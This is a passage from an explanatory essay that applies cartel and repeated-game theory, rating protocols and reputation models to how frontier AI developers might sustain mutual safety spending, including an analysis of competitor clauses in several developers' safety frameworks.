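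The collapse at six developers also depends on holding the gain from cooperation fixed. If each developer's compliance were still worth 0.5 to every developer, whatever the group's size, a larger group would have more to lose. The threat would then work for any number from four to 19, but the developers would still spend more than half their time in reversion. The threat works less well in a small group whose members gain little from each other's safety work, or in a large group whose members add little to each other's safety.

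### Rarer and harsher triggers

In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (1983), Porter studied how a cartel should best choose its trigger price and the length of its reversions. Firms should usually produce somewhat more than the output that maximises their joint profit. This gives up some profit in good times but weakens the temptation to cheat, so the cartel needs fewer or shorter price wars. An equivalent for AI would be a lower recommended share of safety spending, which developers would find easier to sustain.

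Porter also found that it is often best never to return to cooperation after a trigger, according to a 1992 survey by David Pearce quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005). This harsher penalty lets the cartel set a lower trigger price, which honest firms will seldom hit by accident.

In *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti let the firms use any symmetric rule, including rules without a fixed reversion. They found that the best rule needs only two continuations. After each period, the firms either restart the best equilibrium available or begin the worst one. Intermediate penalties are inefficient because the firms would have to impose them after more kinds of signal, including some that are weak evidence of cheating. Similarly, a school that expels pupils only for offences nobody commits by accident will punish fewer innocent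 pupils than one that gives detention for anything suspicious.

Applied to the four developers, this reasoning changes the results considerably.

| Trigger | Reversion | Average time to a trigger when all comply | Value today, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer measured below 7.4% | 6 periods | 3 periods | 4.1 |
| Two or more measured below 7.4% | 15 periods | 19 periods | 7.3 |
| Any developer measured below 4.4% | Permanent | 98 periods | 9.2 |

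If developers respond only to two or more low grades, they need a longer reversion but avoid most false alarms. This rule also works for six developers, who revert for 14 periods at a time and spend about 62% of the time in reversion. It fails only at eight. The collapse of collective punishment at six developers is therefore specific to one crude trigger, and better triggers work for larger groups.

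The permanent threat's apparent advantage depends on measurement errors following a bell curve even at the extremes. If they do, a developer that spends 10% has about one chance in 400 of being measured below 4.4%. But if one audit in a hundred went badly wrong, perhaps because logs were missing, and produced a reading that low, the expected penalty for under-spending would fall from 0.53 to 0.38 and would no longer deter it. The 4.4% threshold also fails to deter small shortfalls, because a developer that cut its share to 8.5% would save 0.29 and lose only about 0.14 in expectation. A rating body that is unsure about its rare, large errors would be reckless to base a permanent collapse on one measurement.

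### Railways in the 1880s and pairs in a laboratory

In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars are part of how a successful cartel works. A cartel that was breaking up would have price wars and then disappear. Economists had previously read a sudden price war as a sign that a cartel had failed, so some argued that governments need not intervene.

Green and Porter considered the American rail freight industry of the 1880s a good match for their assumptions. *A Study of Cartel Stability*, another 1983 paper by Porter, examines the Joint Executive Committee, a railway cartel, from 1880 to 1886. It uses prices, economic conditions and the quantities that individual firms carried to estimate how the industry moved between cooperation and price wars. The estimates correspond roughly to a 2.5% chance each week that cooperation would end, followed by ten weeks of price war. On average, a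 war began about once a year, and wars took up 20% of all weeks, far less than the 67% in the four-developer example.

This supports the idea that cooperation among firms can collapse repeatedly and resume each time. It is weaker evidence about why the price wars started, because a war that follows weak demand and one that follows secret price cuts may look alike in price data. Green and Porter describe the study as presumptive evidence that the industry may have behaved as their model predicts, and they note that at worst its statistical method could misjudge prices during the wars.

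Laboratory experiments remove some of this doubt, because the researchers set the noise themselves. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009), Aoyagi and Fréchette had pairs of participants play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without seeing each other's choices. Both saw the same signal, which reflected their choices with some random error, and the researchers varied the size of the error. Participants cooperated less as the signal became noisier, in line with the theory. The experiment shows that people can use a shared, unreliable signal. But it involved only two players at a time, and the example suggests that two is the easiest case.

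### What changes when the product is safety

The public bears more risk when developers stop cooperating on safety, whereas a cartel's customers get lower prices when it stops cooperating. In the earlier illustration, under-spending doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. If each period lasts a year and developers spend 67% of their time in reversion, the average chance would be about 1.7%. That would still be better than no compliance, but it would deliver only a third of the possible improvement, and a disaster during a reversion could do damage that later cooperation would not undo. Governments would also have good reason to interrupt the reversion or ask developers to forgive a low grade, whereas customers seldom object to a price war.

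Some developers might refuse to take part in the punishment. Suppose that one of the four would keep up its safety spending whatever happened, because its managers or staff believe in it. During a reversion, the other three would still receive the 0.5 units of benefit that it provides, so they would lose only half as much as before. Even if the collapse were permanent, an under-spender's expected loss would be 0.42, less than the 0.5 it saves. Such a developer makes it harder to discipline the others under this scheme, so the threat of collective punishment is a poor fit for its industry.

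Green and Porter list four conditions for their model to apply to an industry. The industry must be stable over time, output must be the only thing firms can vary, all information except each firm's own output must be public, and the signal firms watch must be an imperfect guide to their conduct. Frontier AI clearly meets the last condition. It has little stability, since costs and capabilities change from year to year. The grades would be public, but developers don't know each other's costs well.

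The two cases differ most in the condition on output. In the cartel, an extra tonne lowers the common price by the same amount whoever produced it. Even if the firms suspected one member, they could not cut the price for that firm alone. AI developers are rated by name, and customers or governments can treat one company worse than the rest.

In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin studied what players can achieve when they see only a noisy public signal but care a great deal about the future. Their main condition is that the signal must distinguish statistically between one player's departures and another's. Individual grades meet this condition in the running example because a developer's under-spending raises only its own chance of a low grade. A market price does not meet it because a given increase in output changes the price in the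 same way whichever firm produces it.

When the signal passes the test, and also reveals each player's own departures well enough, patient players can get arbitrarily close to any feasible set of payoffs that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. The group can punish a player under suspicion without destroying value, by shifting some of that player's future payoffs to the others. A false alarm then lowers one developer's payoff and raises the others'. With a collective penalty, the average loss of 0.59 in the four-developer example would remain however patient the developers became.

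The theorem describes what happens as the discount factor approaches 1, so it doesn't guarantee that four developers with a factor of 0.9 will find such an arrangement, or that a rating body could easily design one. But it does remove the main reason for punishing everybody. The cartel resorts to a general price war because it can't tell which member may have cheated, whereas a rating body that publishes separate grades can penalise the low-rated developer alone.

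### Competitor clauses in developers' safety frameworks

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Some of these frameworks have clauses that make a precaution depend on what rivals do. These clauses can look like trigger strategies. To work as one, a clause would need a signal that everyone sees, a response that makes the offender lose more than it gained, and a way back to cooperation.

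OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

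Requiring rigorous confirmation works like a strict trigger and should keep false alarms rare. The other conditions, though, remove most of the penalty. OpenAI's response hurts a rival only to the extent that it makes the world less safe or the industry less trusted, and OpenAI promises to avoid a meaningful increase in risk. The clause also sets no date or condition for restoring the safeguards. It lets OpenAI adapt to a rival's under-spending but gives the rival little reason not to under-spend.

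Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes rivals into account when the company decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. The framework also states that some precautions protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection. This argument is about how much good a precaution does, so it applies whether or not any rival has broken an understanding. A company following it would relax its precautions because they do less good once everyone else has relaxed theirs. Rivals may regret the result, but the policy isn't designed to deter them.

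Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) explains that the company's earlier policy promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low regardless of what others did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits to the recommendations only in certain situations. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

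An appendix lists three commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

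Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors comes closest to a trigger strategy, because it is a promise to cooperate with those who cooperate. A rival that makes its safety work visible can gain Anthropic's matching restraint. But the promise applies only when *all* the relevant competitors provide strong evidence, so, like the collective penalty, it weakens as the number of competitors grows. If each compliant rival had a 90% chance of convincing Anthropic, three rivals would all succeed 73% of the time and five only 59%. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The policy also leaves the company free to take precautions outside these scenarios, including a pause, which is good for safety but makes its response to a rival harder to predict.

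None of the three companies ties its response to a common published signal or fixes how long a relaxation would last. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses are better described as exits, and Anthropic's appendix as a conditional offer. Exits could still cause something like a reversion if one developer lowers its safeguards after misjudging a rival and the others respond by lowering theirs. No rule would then require any of them to restore their safeguards.

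The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, raised a similar concern. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, and one reviewer criticised the position that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". According to the index, this encourages a collective race to the bottom. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This may affect how harshly they judge the companies, but anyone can check the conditional wording in the frameworks.

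Defenders of the clauses can reply that an unconditional promise was never on offer. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which helps explain Anthropic's February 2026 revision, notes that earlier versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but they worry that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That risk matters more here than the wording of the clauses. Under a trigger strategy, a developer that relaxes its precautions is carrying out a penalty everyone expected, and everyone knows when it will end. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is responding to a rival or simply wanted to spend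 less.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds the document describes (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The new version could specify what evidence about a rival counts, how far safeguards may fall and what would restore them.

Recent offers to pause development leave similar gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped simultaneously on identical, verifiable terms. The companies have not defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. In Green and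 Porter's model, the firms' agreement can work only if all three are settled. Reversion starts when the market price falls below the trigger price, and it lasts for a fixed period. No firm decides when it starts, because none controls the market price.

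## Penalising only the low-rated developer: how a rating protocol works

When a penalty falls on the low-rated developer alone, the other three can keep up their safety spending. The low-rated developer might lose customers to a rival, say, or miss out on a government contract. Suppose that a low grade costs a developer an amount *L* in the next period, after which only its newest grade matters. Under-spending still saves 0.5 now and raises the chance of a low grade from 10% to 50%. Complying therefore pays if

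(0.5 − 0.1) × 0.9 × *L* ≥ 0.5,

which requires a penalty of at least 1.39. In general, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, multiplied by the discount factor and by the penalty, must be at least as large as the saving.

A compliant developer still gets a low grade by mistake in one period out of ten, so it loses an average of 0.1 × 1.39, or about 0.14, per period to mistaken penalties. Each developer's expected loss is the same whether there are two developers or twenty, because no developer's penalty depends on another's grade.

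### Individual and collective penalties compared

When any low grade starts a reversion for all four developers, a penalty follows 34% of cooperative periods, and under-spending raises that chance by 29 percentage points. When only the low-rated developer is penalised, the figures are 10% and 40 points. The loss from mistaken penalties is proportional to the chance of a penalty under cooperation divided by the increase from under-spending. That ratio is about 1.2 under the collective scheme and 0.25 under the individual one.

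If nobody ever made a mistake, cooperation would be worth 10 to each developer in today's terms. Individual penalties reduce this to 8.75, whatever the number of developers. Under the simple collective trigger, cooperation is worth 6.8 with two developers, 4.1 with four and 2.2 with five.

Some of the better collective triggers came closer. With four developers, a permanent collapse after any measurement below 4.4% was worth 9.2, more than 8.75. But an individual scheme can also require stronger evidence before penalising a developer.

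| Pass mark | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Mildest sufficient penalty | Cost of mistakes per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 26% | 74% | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| 7.4% | 10% | 50% | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 6.0% | 2.3% | 24% | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 4.4% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 8.6 | 0.02 |

At a pass mark of 4.4%, individual penalties leave each developer with 9.8. But this requires a penalty of 8.6, which would take almost everything a developer expects to gain from cooperation, and a penalty that large may not be available. A low pass mark also still relies on the bell curve and does little to deter small shortfalls.

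Under an individual penalty, unlike a reversion, even the low-rated developer has a reason to comply. Its next grade depends only on its next measurement, so, like every other developer, it weighs saving 0.5 now against losing 1.39 later.

However, the developers cannot impose the penalty by withholding their own safety work, because nobody can exclude just one of the four from the benefit of a lower chance of disaster. The penalty has to be the loss of something that others can withhold from a single developer, such as customers' business. Xu and colleagues' network security model avoids this problem, because a network can protect one neighbour without protecting another.

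### A rating protocol for computer networks

A rating protocol specifies the grades, the action recommended to each participant, how signals change the grades, and how others treat participants with each grade. The protocol that Xu and colleagues designed repeats the same steps every period.

1. Each network decides whether to filter its outgoing traffic for malware, at a cost of *c* per unit of time.
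2. A network that filters does so more carefully for high-rated receivers than for low-rated ones. A unit of traffic carries malware with probability *p*₁ if the receiver has a high grade and with a larger probability *p*₀ if it has a low one.
3. The rating agency measures whether each network followed its recommendation. It gets this wrong with probability ε, whether the network complied or not.
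4. A network that the agency measures as compliant starts the next period with a high grade, and any other network starts with a low one. Older grades have no effect.

Filtering costs the same however carefully the network does it, so a network that filters at all loses nothing by treating low-rated neighbours as the agency recommends. The agency therefore only has to influence whether the network filters.

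Suppose that the agency recommends filtering to every network. Let *v* be the amount of traffic a network receives per unit of time, and let each unit that carries malware cost it 1 to clean up. *T* now stands for the length of a rating period, rather than the number of periods in a reversion. The discount factor from one period to the next is e^(−β*T*), where β is the discount rate, so a longer period means a smaller factor. The value of holding a high grade is then

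*U*₁ = −(*p*₁·*v* + *c*)·*T* + e^(−β*T*)·[(1 − ε)·*U*₁ + ε·*U*₀],

and the value *U*₀ of holding a low grade is the same except that *p*₀ replaces *p*₁ in the first term. The first term is this period's cost of cleaning up and filtering. The second is the discounted value of the next period, in which a compliant network has a high grade unless the agency made a mistake.

The published equation has a minus sign before the second term. This must be a mistake, because a minus sign would count future costs as gains, and no network would ever invest. The incentive condition the paper later uses requires a plus sign.

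To find that condition, compare one period of filtering with one period of skipping it. Skipping saves *cT* and swaps the probabilities in the square brackets, so that the network keeps a high grade only if the agency errs. Filtering is therefore at least as good if

e^(−β*T*)·(1 − 2ε)·(*U*₁ − *U*₀) ≥ *cT*.

The second terms of *U*₁ and *U*₀ are identical, so the two values differ only by the extra clean-up cost of one period with a low grade, (*p*₀ − *p*₁)·*vT*. Substituting this and dividing by *T* gives

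e^(−β*T*)·(1 − 2ε)·(*p*₀ − *p*₁)·*v* ≥ *c*.

This is the developers' condition in different notation. The detection rate is 1 − ε and the false-alarm rate is ε, so their difference is 1 − 2ε. The penalty per unit of time is (*p*₀ − *p*₁)·*v*, and the saving is *c*.

A harsher penalty than necessary deters nobody further and makes every mistake more costly. The agency should therefore give high-rated networks the best filtering available and low-rated ones filtering that is just bad enough to satisfy the condition:

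*p*₀ − *p*₁ = *c*·e^(β*T*)/((1 − 2ε)·*v*).

A compliant network suffers this penalty a fraction ε of the time. Multiplying ε by the penalty gives an efficiency loss of *c*·*g*(*T*) per unit of time, where

*g*(*T*) = e^(β*T*)·ε(*T*)/(1 − 2ε(*T*))

is the efficiency-loss factor, and ε(*T*) is the error rate when the agency measures for a period of length *T*. In the developers' example, where the two kinds of error differ, the corresponding factor is 0.1/(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.28. Multiplying it by the saving of 0.5 gives the 0.14 found earlier.

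One of the paper's simulations has eight networks that each send one unit of traffic to every other, a filtering cost of 0.3, a discount rate of 0.2, and malware in 30% of unfiltered traffic and 5% of fully filtered traffic. With no filtering, each network would spend 2.1 per unit of time on cleaning up. If all of them filtered fully without needing an incentive, each would spend 0.65, including the cost of the filter. If the agency publishes ratings every five units of time and is wrong 3.7% of the time, the mildest penalty sufficient for compliance lets malware into about 18% of the traffic that low-rated networks receive. The average cost per network is then 0.68, an efficiency loss of about 0.03. Recommending no filtering for low-rated networks would double that loss to about 0.06 without making any network more willing to comply.

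The same filtering quality hurts a network less if it receives less traffic. A uniform penalty must therefore be large enough to persuade the network with the least traffic to invest, which makes it larger than the others need. For this reason, it can sometimes be better to recommend that a few networks do not invest.

Xu and colleagues also compared their protocol with two schemes that need no grades. In tit-for-tat, a network that receives unfiltered traffic from a neighbour sends unfiltered traffic back in the next period. This did about as well as the rating when networks were patient, but it failed when they were impatient, and it can't work where traffic flows in only one direction. Under permanent collective punishment, every network eventually stopped filtering, because a false alarm was certain to occur.

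### How long to measure before publishing a grade

A longer rating period gives the agency more observations and so reduces its errors, but it also delays the penalty. In their simulations, Xu and colleagues use the error function

ε(*T*) = *w*/(*T* + 2*w*),

where a larger *w* means that errors fall more slowly as the period grows. With this function, ε/(1 − 2ε) simplifies to *w*/*T*, so the efficiency-loss factor is

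*g*(*T*) = *w*·e^(β*T*)/*T*.

Setting the factor's derivative to zero gives a best period of *T* = 1/β, where the factor equals e·β·*w*. This period depends only on the networks' patience, but the resulting loss also grows in proportion to *w*.

At a discount rate of 0.2, the best period is five units of time. If *w* is 0.2, this period gives a loss factor of 0.11. Publishing after every unit would raise the loss factor to 0.24 because of the extra mistakes, while waiting eight units would raise it to 0.12. In the eight-network example, however, a period of nine units would be too long for any scheme to work, because even a complete lack of filtering would deter nobody if it were delayed that long.

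The same error function raises a problem for one of the paper's main claims. Its first theorem states that a scheme exists at any discount rate, however impatient the networks, provided that

ε(0) ≤ ½·(1 − *c*/*m*),

where *m* is the largest penalty available, the difference between no filtering and full filtering for the network that receives the least traffic. The idea is to make the period so short that the delay hardly matters. That works only if a measurement over a very short period is still informative. In the eight-network example, its error rate must be at most 41%. Under the error function above, it is exactly 50% at *T* = 0, whatever the value of *w*. The agency might as well toss a coin.

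The theorem is sound, but it does not cover the simulated error function. For that function, the incentive condition fails at every period length if networks are too impatient. In the eight-network example with *w* at 0.2, the limit is a discount rate of about 3.3, at which a payoff one unit of time away is worth less than 4% of its value today. Few organisations are that impatient. But the limit is inversely proportional to *w*, so it is only 0.33 when *w* is 2. The paper can therefore defensibly claim only that a scheme exists if participants are patient enough given the quality of the measurement.

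Safety spending probably resembles the simulated case, since one week's share of computing power is a poor guide to a developer's usual practice. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005) likewise shows, for a simple game between one long-lived and one short-lived player, that the prospects for efficient cooperation under very frequent monitoring depend on how the signals change as the period shrinks. A rating body therefore can't assume that publishing more often will strengthen incentives.

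The length of a period also determines both how long players must stick to an action and how long they wait for information, and a rating body may need to separate the two. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes between shortening the first and shortening the second. Both changes have the same effect as a lower interest rate when monitoring is perfect, but they have to be studied separately when it is imperfect. Xu and colleagues change both at once, because a network in their model waits for a new grade before deciding whether to filter.

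AI developers can change their budgets between grades. Suppose each period in the running example is a quarter, and the rating body publishes one grade a year based on the average of four quarterly measurements. If the errors are independent, averaging halves the standard deviation to 1 percentage point, so a pass mark of 8.7% gives a 10% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate for developers that under-spend all year. If developers had to fix their spending for the whole year, a penalty of 3.3 would be enough, and each would lose about 0.08 per quarter to false alarms instead of 0.14.

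But a developer could under-spend in the first quarter alone. It would save 0.5 and raise its chance of a low grade by only 16 percentage points, with the penalty a year away. Preventing this requires a penalty of about 4.7, and mistakes then cost 0.12 per quarter. The yearly grade is still an improvement, but only a small one. Unannounced checks during the year, each counted separately toward the grade, might recover some of the difference.

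### When rivals gain what the low-rated developer loses

Greater patience does little to reduce the loss from mistaken penalties, which falls only from 0.14 to 0.125 per period as the discount factor approaches 1. To reduce it further, the developers need a penalty that wastes less or a rule that applies it less often.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, put a figure on the remedy in Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem, which is to shift payoffs from the suspect to others. They study firms that agree to tell each other about cyberattacks and security flaws. Disclosure is costly, so each firm prefers to stay quiet and learn from the others. A public monitor rates how fully each firm discloses, with separate false-alarm and detection rates. In one version of their two-firm example, nothing changes if both firms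 get the same rating. If only one gets a bad rating, its future payoffs fall by

disclosure cost/(detection rate − false-alarm rate),

and the other firm's future payoffs rise by the same amount.

In the running example, the transfer would be 0.5/0.4, or 1.25 in today's terms, which is equivalent to 1.39 a period later. When both firms comply, each has a 9% chance of being the only one with a bad rating and a 9% chance of being the only one with a good rating. Mistaken penalties therefore cost neither firm anything on average, but a firm that stops disclosing still expects to lose as much as it saves.

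When a customer leaves a low-rated AI developer for a competitor, the penalty is a transfer of this kind, but a cancelled project that nobody else takes up is a loss to the whole industry. The more of the penalty that consists of business moving between developers, the less the industry loses from rating errors. But each developer then profits from a rival's low rating, which gives it a reason to lobby the rating body or make false complaints. Naghizadeh and Liu acknowledge that their model leaves out firms that misreport their beliefs about a rival.

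The second remedy comes from *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring*, a 2015 paper by Xiao and van der Schaar. Users of an online platform take turns doing work for strangers. Good work benefits the client more than it burdens the person doing it, but bad work always takes less effort. The client reports the quality, with some chance of error, and the platform gives each user one of two ratings. It then recommends one of three plans for the next period: everybody serves everybody well, everybody serves badly, or users serve well only those rated at least as high as themselves.

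The first result concerns fixed rules, which always recommend the same plan when the same number of users have low ratings. In an example with five users and a 10% error rate, Xiao and van der Schaar searched through all 729 such rules, each combined with thousands of ways of updating the ratings. The best combination achieved 69% of the greatest possible benefit with a discount factor of 0.7 and 72% with a discount factor of 0.9999, so extra patience helped very little, as in the running example.

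A plan that uses only high and low ratings can get arbitrarily close to the greatest possible benefit if users are patient enough and the error rate is below one half. To do so, it must depend on the platform's history as well as on current ratings, and its penalties must treat low-rated users worse than high-rated ones. If everyone is penalised together, as in Green and Porter's cartel, some loss remains however patient the users are.

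The platform's recommendations depend on history because it has to penalise low ratings only often enough to deter bad work. In one simulation with ten users, six had low ratings in the third period and the platform penalised them. Two periods later seven had low ratings, but the platform recommended good service for everybody because it had imposed a penalty so recently. The more patient users are, the longer the gaps between penalties can be. The platform doesn't have to store its whole history. It needs only two running totals, one of what it owes to high-rated users and one of what it owes to low-rated users.

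A rating body for AI could imitate this by recommending leniency after a recent round of penalties. It would have to explain why the same grade had serious consequences in March and none in June, and customers might not follow such advice. A fixed rule under which each developer loses 0.14 per period may be preferable to a better rule that people don't understand. The method also requires the body to know its error rate approximately. In the simulations, misjudging the error rate by less than half changed the total benefit by less than 5%.

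### Penalties that lose their force

It must be possible to impose the penalty of 1.39 after every low grade. This is always possible in Xu and colleagues' protocol, because a network that regains its high grade also regains the best filtering, and so has as much to lose as before. If each low grade does lasting damage, the next one may carry a smaller penalty.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, found this weakness in systems that check companies running AI models for others. Such a company leaves a deposit and loses part of it if an audit catches it using a cheaper model than it promised. Designers usually check that the expected loss from cheating once exceeds the saving. But the company forfeits a fraction of whatever deposit remains, so each penalty is smaller than the last, while the saving stays the same. All three deployed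 systems they examined passed the usual check, but none deterred a company that cheated repeatedly, which could earn roughly 1.5% to 8% more than an honest one.

Suppose a low grade harms a developer only by destroying a fifth of its remaining goodwill. If the first low grade causes a loss of 1.39, the second causes a loss of only 1.11, which is too little to deter under-spending. A single false alarm would therefore make a compliant developer prefer to under-spend. For the threat to still deter under-spending after three low grades, the loss from the first would have to be 2.7. A compliant developer gets three low grades in about thirty periods, so a rating system meant to last must let developers regain lost goodwill.

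### How an uncertain standard can cause over-compliance

So far, a developer could only comply or under-spend by a fixed amount. If it can choose any level of spending, the risk of a mistaken low grade may lead it to spend more than the rating body asks. Legal scholars noticed the same effect among people who are unsure what standard a court will apply. Craswell and Calfee's *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) covers the legal side, and *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) gives the mathematics.

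In their model, a defendant chooses how much risk to impose on others, and a court holds it liable if the risk exceeds a standard that it could not know exactly in advance. The chance of escaping liability altogether encourages the defendant to take too little care. But each extra precaution also reduces its chance of having to pay full damages, which encourages it to take too much. Similarly, a driver who knows that speed cameras are unreliable and fines are heavy may drive well below the limit. Either effect can be stronger, even if courts are equally likely to err on the strict side and the lenient side.

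The second incentive exists because the penalty jumps from nothing to a large sum at the line. Calfee and Craswell show that if someone just over the line pays only for the harm beyond the permitted amount, uncertainty leads to too little care, never too much. A two-grade rating has the same kind of jump, so adding more grades, with smaller differences in treatment between them, would make over-compliance less likely.

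Their analysis also corrects the common rule of setting a penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of punishment. When the only choice is whether to offend, and innocent people are sometimes punished, the harm should be divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the developers, this means dividing the harm of 0.5 by 0.4 rather than by the 0.5 chance of punishment, which gives the 1.25 in today's terms that the transfer required. When conduct can vary by small amounts, the right fixed penalty is the marginal harm divided by the marginal change in the chance of punishment.

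The same reasoning gives the penalty that would make a developer choose exactly 10%. Each percentage point of safety spending costs the developer 0.19. At a true share of 10%, a small increase in spending lowers the chance of a low grade by 8.6 percentage points per point spent. The required penalty is therefore 0.19/0.086, or about 2.2, the same penalty needed to deter very small shortfalls. Any other penalty leads to a different share, assuming that a harsher grade for extremely low measurements stops the developer from spending almost nothing.

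| Loss from a low grade, in today's terms | Developer's best safety share |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 8.8% |
| 2.2 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 11.0% |
| 10 | 11.7% |

The mildest penalty that deters a cut to 7.4% thus leaves a developer 1.2 points short of the recommendation. Penalties above 2.2 cause over-compliance, though even a very large one adds less than 2 points. Risk-averse developers would go further, as risk-averse defendants do in Calfee and Craswell's model.

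Over-compliance is wasteful in the legal model because the standard is, by assumption, the best level of care for society. A recommended safety share is not necessarily the best level. If spending above 10% were as productive as spending below it, each extra unit would return twice its cost to the four developers combined, before counting any benefit to the public. The extra money would be wasted mainly if it went to work that raised the measured share without making systems safer.

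A rating body that wants to prevent over-compliance can adjust only the pass mark, because customers and governments determine the penalty for a low grade. If that penalty turned out to be 5, lowering the pass mark from 7.4% to 6.4% would bring the developer's best share back down to 10% and reduce its false-alarm rate to about 3.5%. The body would not need to know the penalty in advance. It could adjust the pass mark according to whether measured shares settled above or below 10% on average.

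## Ratings as reputation: learning what kind of developer this is

A developer can lose business after a low grade in two ways. Customers may follow a rule that penalises whoever was last rated low, as in the rating protocol, without drawing any conclusion about the developer. Or they may treat the grade as evidence of what the developer is like and expect worse from it in future.

In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) distinguish two meanings of "reputation". Under a rule, "reputation" is just a name for a record that everyone has agreed to act on. A long run of high grades gives nobody a reason to expect more compliance than at the start, because the remaining game is the same. In the approach they concentrate on, outsiders don't know a player's type, and the player's reputation is their belief about it. For the running example, suppose a committed developer complies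 in every period whatever it costs, while an opportunistic one complies only when it benefits from doing so. A developer's reputation is then the probability outsiders assign to its being committed.

### How grades change beliefs

Suppose outsiders start with a 10% belief that a developer is committed, which is odds of 1 to 9, and expect an opportunistic developer to under-spend. Bayes' rule tells them how to update after each grade:

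new odds = old odds × P(grade if committed)/P(grade if opportunistic).

A committed developer gets a high grade 90% of the time and an under-spending one 50% of the time, so each high grade multiplies the odds that a developer is committed by 1.8. A low grade, which they get 10% and 50% of the time respectively, divides those odds by 5, cancelling almost three high grades. After ten periods, the probability that the developer is committed is 82% if it got one low grade, which is typical of a committed developer, and below 0.1% if it got five, which is typical of an under-spender.

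Outsiders therefore learn quickly, but this can weaken deterrence. Let *S* be the value, as of next period, of having outsiders certain that a developer is committed rather than certain that it is opportunistic. Suppose that the developer's future business is worth *S* times the probability they assign to its being committed. To deter under-spending, a low grade must still leave the developer 1.39 worse off than a high one.

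| High grades in a row so far | Belief now | After another high grade | After a low grade | *S* needed to deter under-spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 17% | 2% | 9.6 |
| 5 | 68% | 79% | 30% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 97.5% | 98.6% | 88.8% | 14 |
| 15 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 236 |

Grades deter under-spending most when outsiders are unsure whether a developer is committed to safety. Once outsiders are convinced that it is, they attribute a low grade to error, so the developer loses almost nothing by under-spending. A developer they have concluded is uncommitted also has little left to lose. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, which models eBay, finds that a seller's effort falls after its first negative rating, so further negative ratings arrive faster.

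### What a patient developer gains from the doubt

An opportunistic player can gain a lot if others believe there is even a small chance that it is committed. Fudenberg and Levine's *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) studies a long-lived player whose conduct others see only through noisy signals. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the idea with a firm that chooses high or low effort and a new customer each period who chooses a customised or a standard product. Each cell gives the firm's payoff, then the customer's.

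| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more than high effort, and a customer prefers the customised product only if high effort is more likely than not. Suppose signals have the running example's error rates and everyone knows that the firm is opportunistic. A formula in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) then implies that a patient firm could average anything from 1 to 1.75 per period, depending on which equilibrium the players reach. The maximum is 0.25 below 2 because of the familiar loss from mistaken penalties.

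If customers instead give a 10% chance to the firm's being committed, it can imitate a committed firm by making high effort every time. Customers who expect low effort will keep being surprised, and each surprise raises their belief, so their doubts can't last for ever. Mailath and Samuelson present a proof by Olivier Gossner that puts a limit on the doubts using relative entropy, a measure of how far a forecast is from the true probabilities. Over the whole game, the customers' expected forecasting errors can add up to no more than −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. In any period when customers think high effort no more likely than low, they give a high grade a probability of at most 0.7 when the truth is 0.9. That is an error of at least

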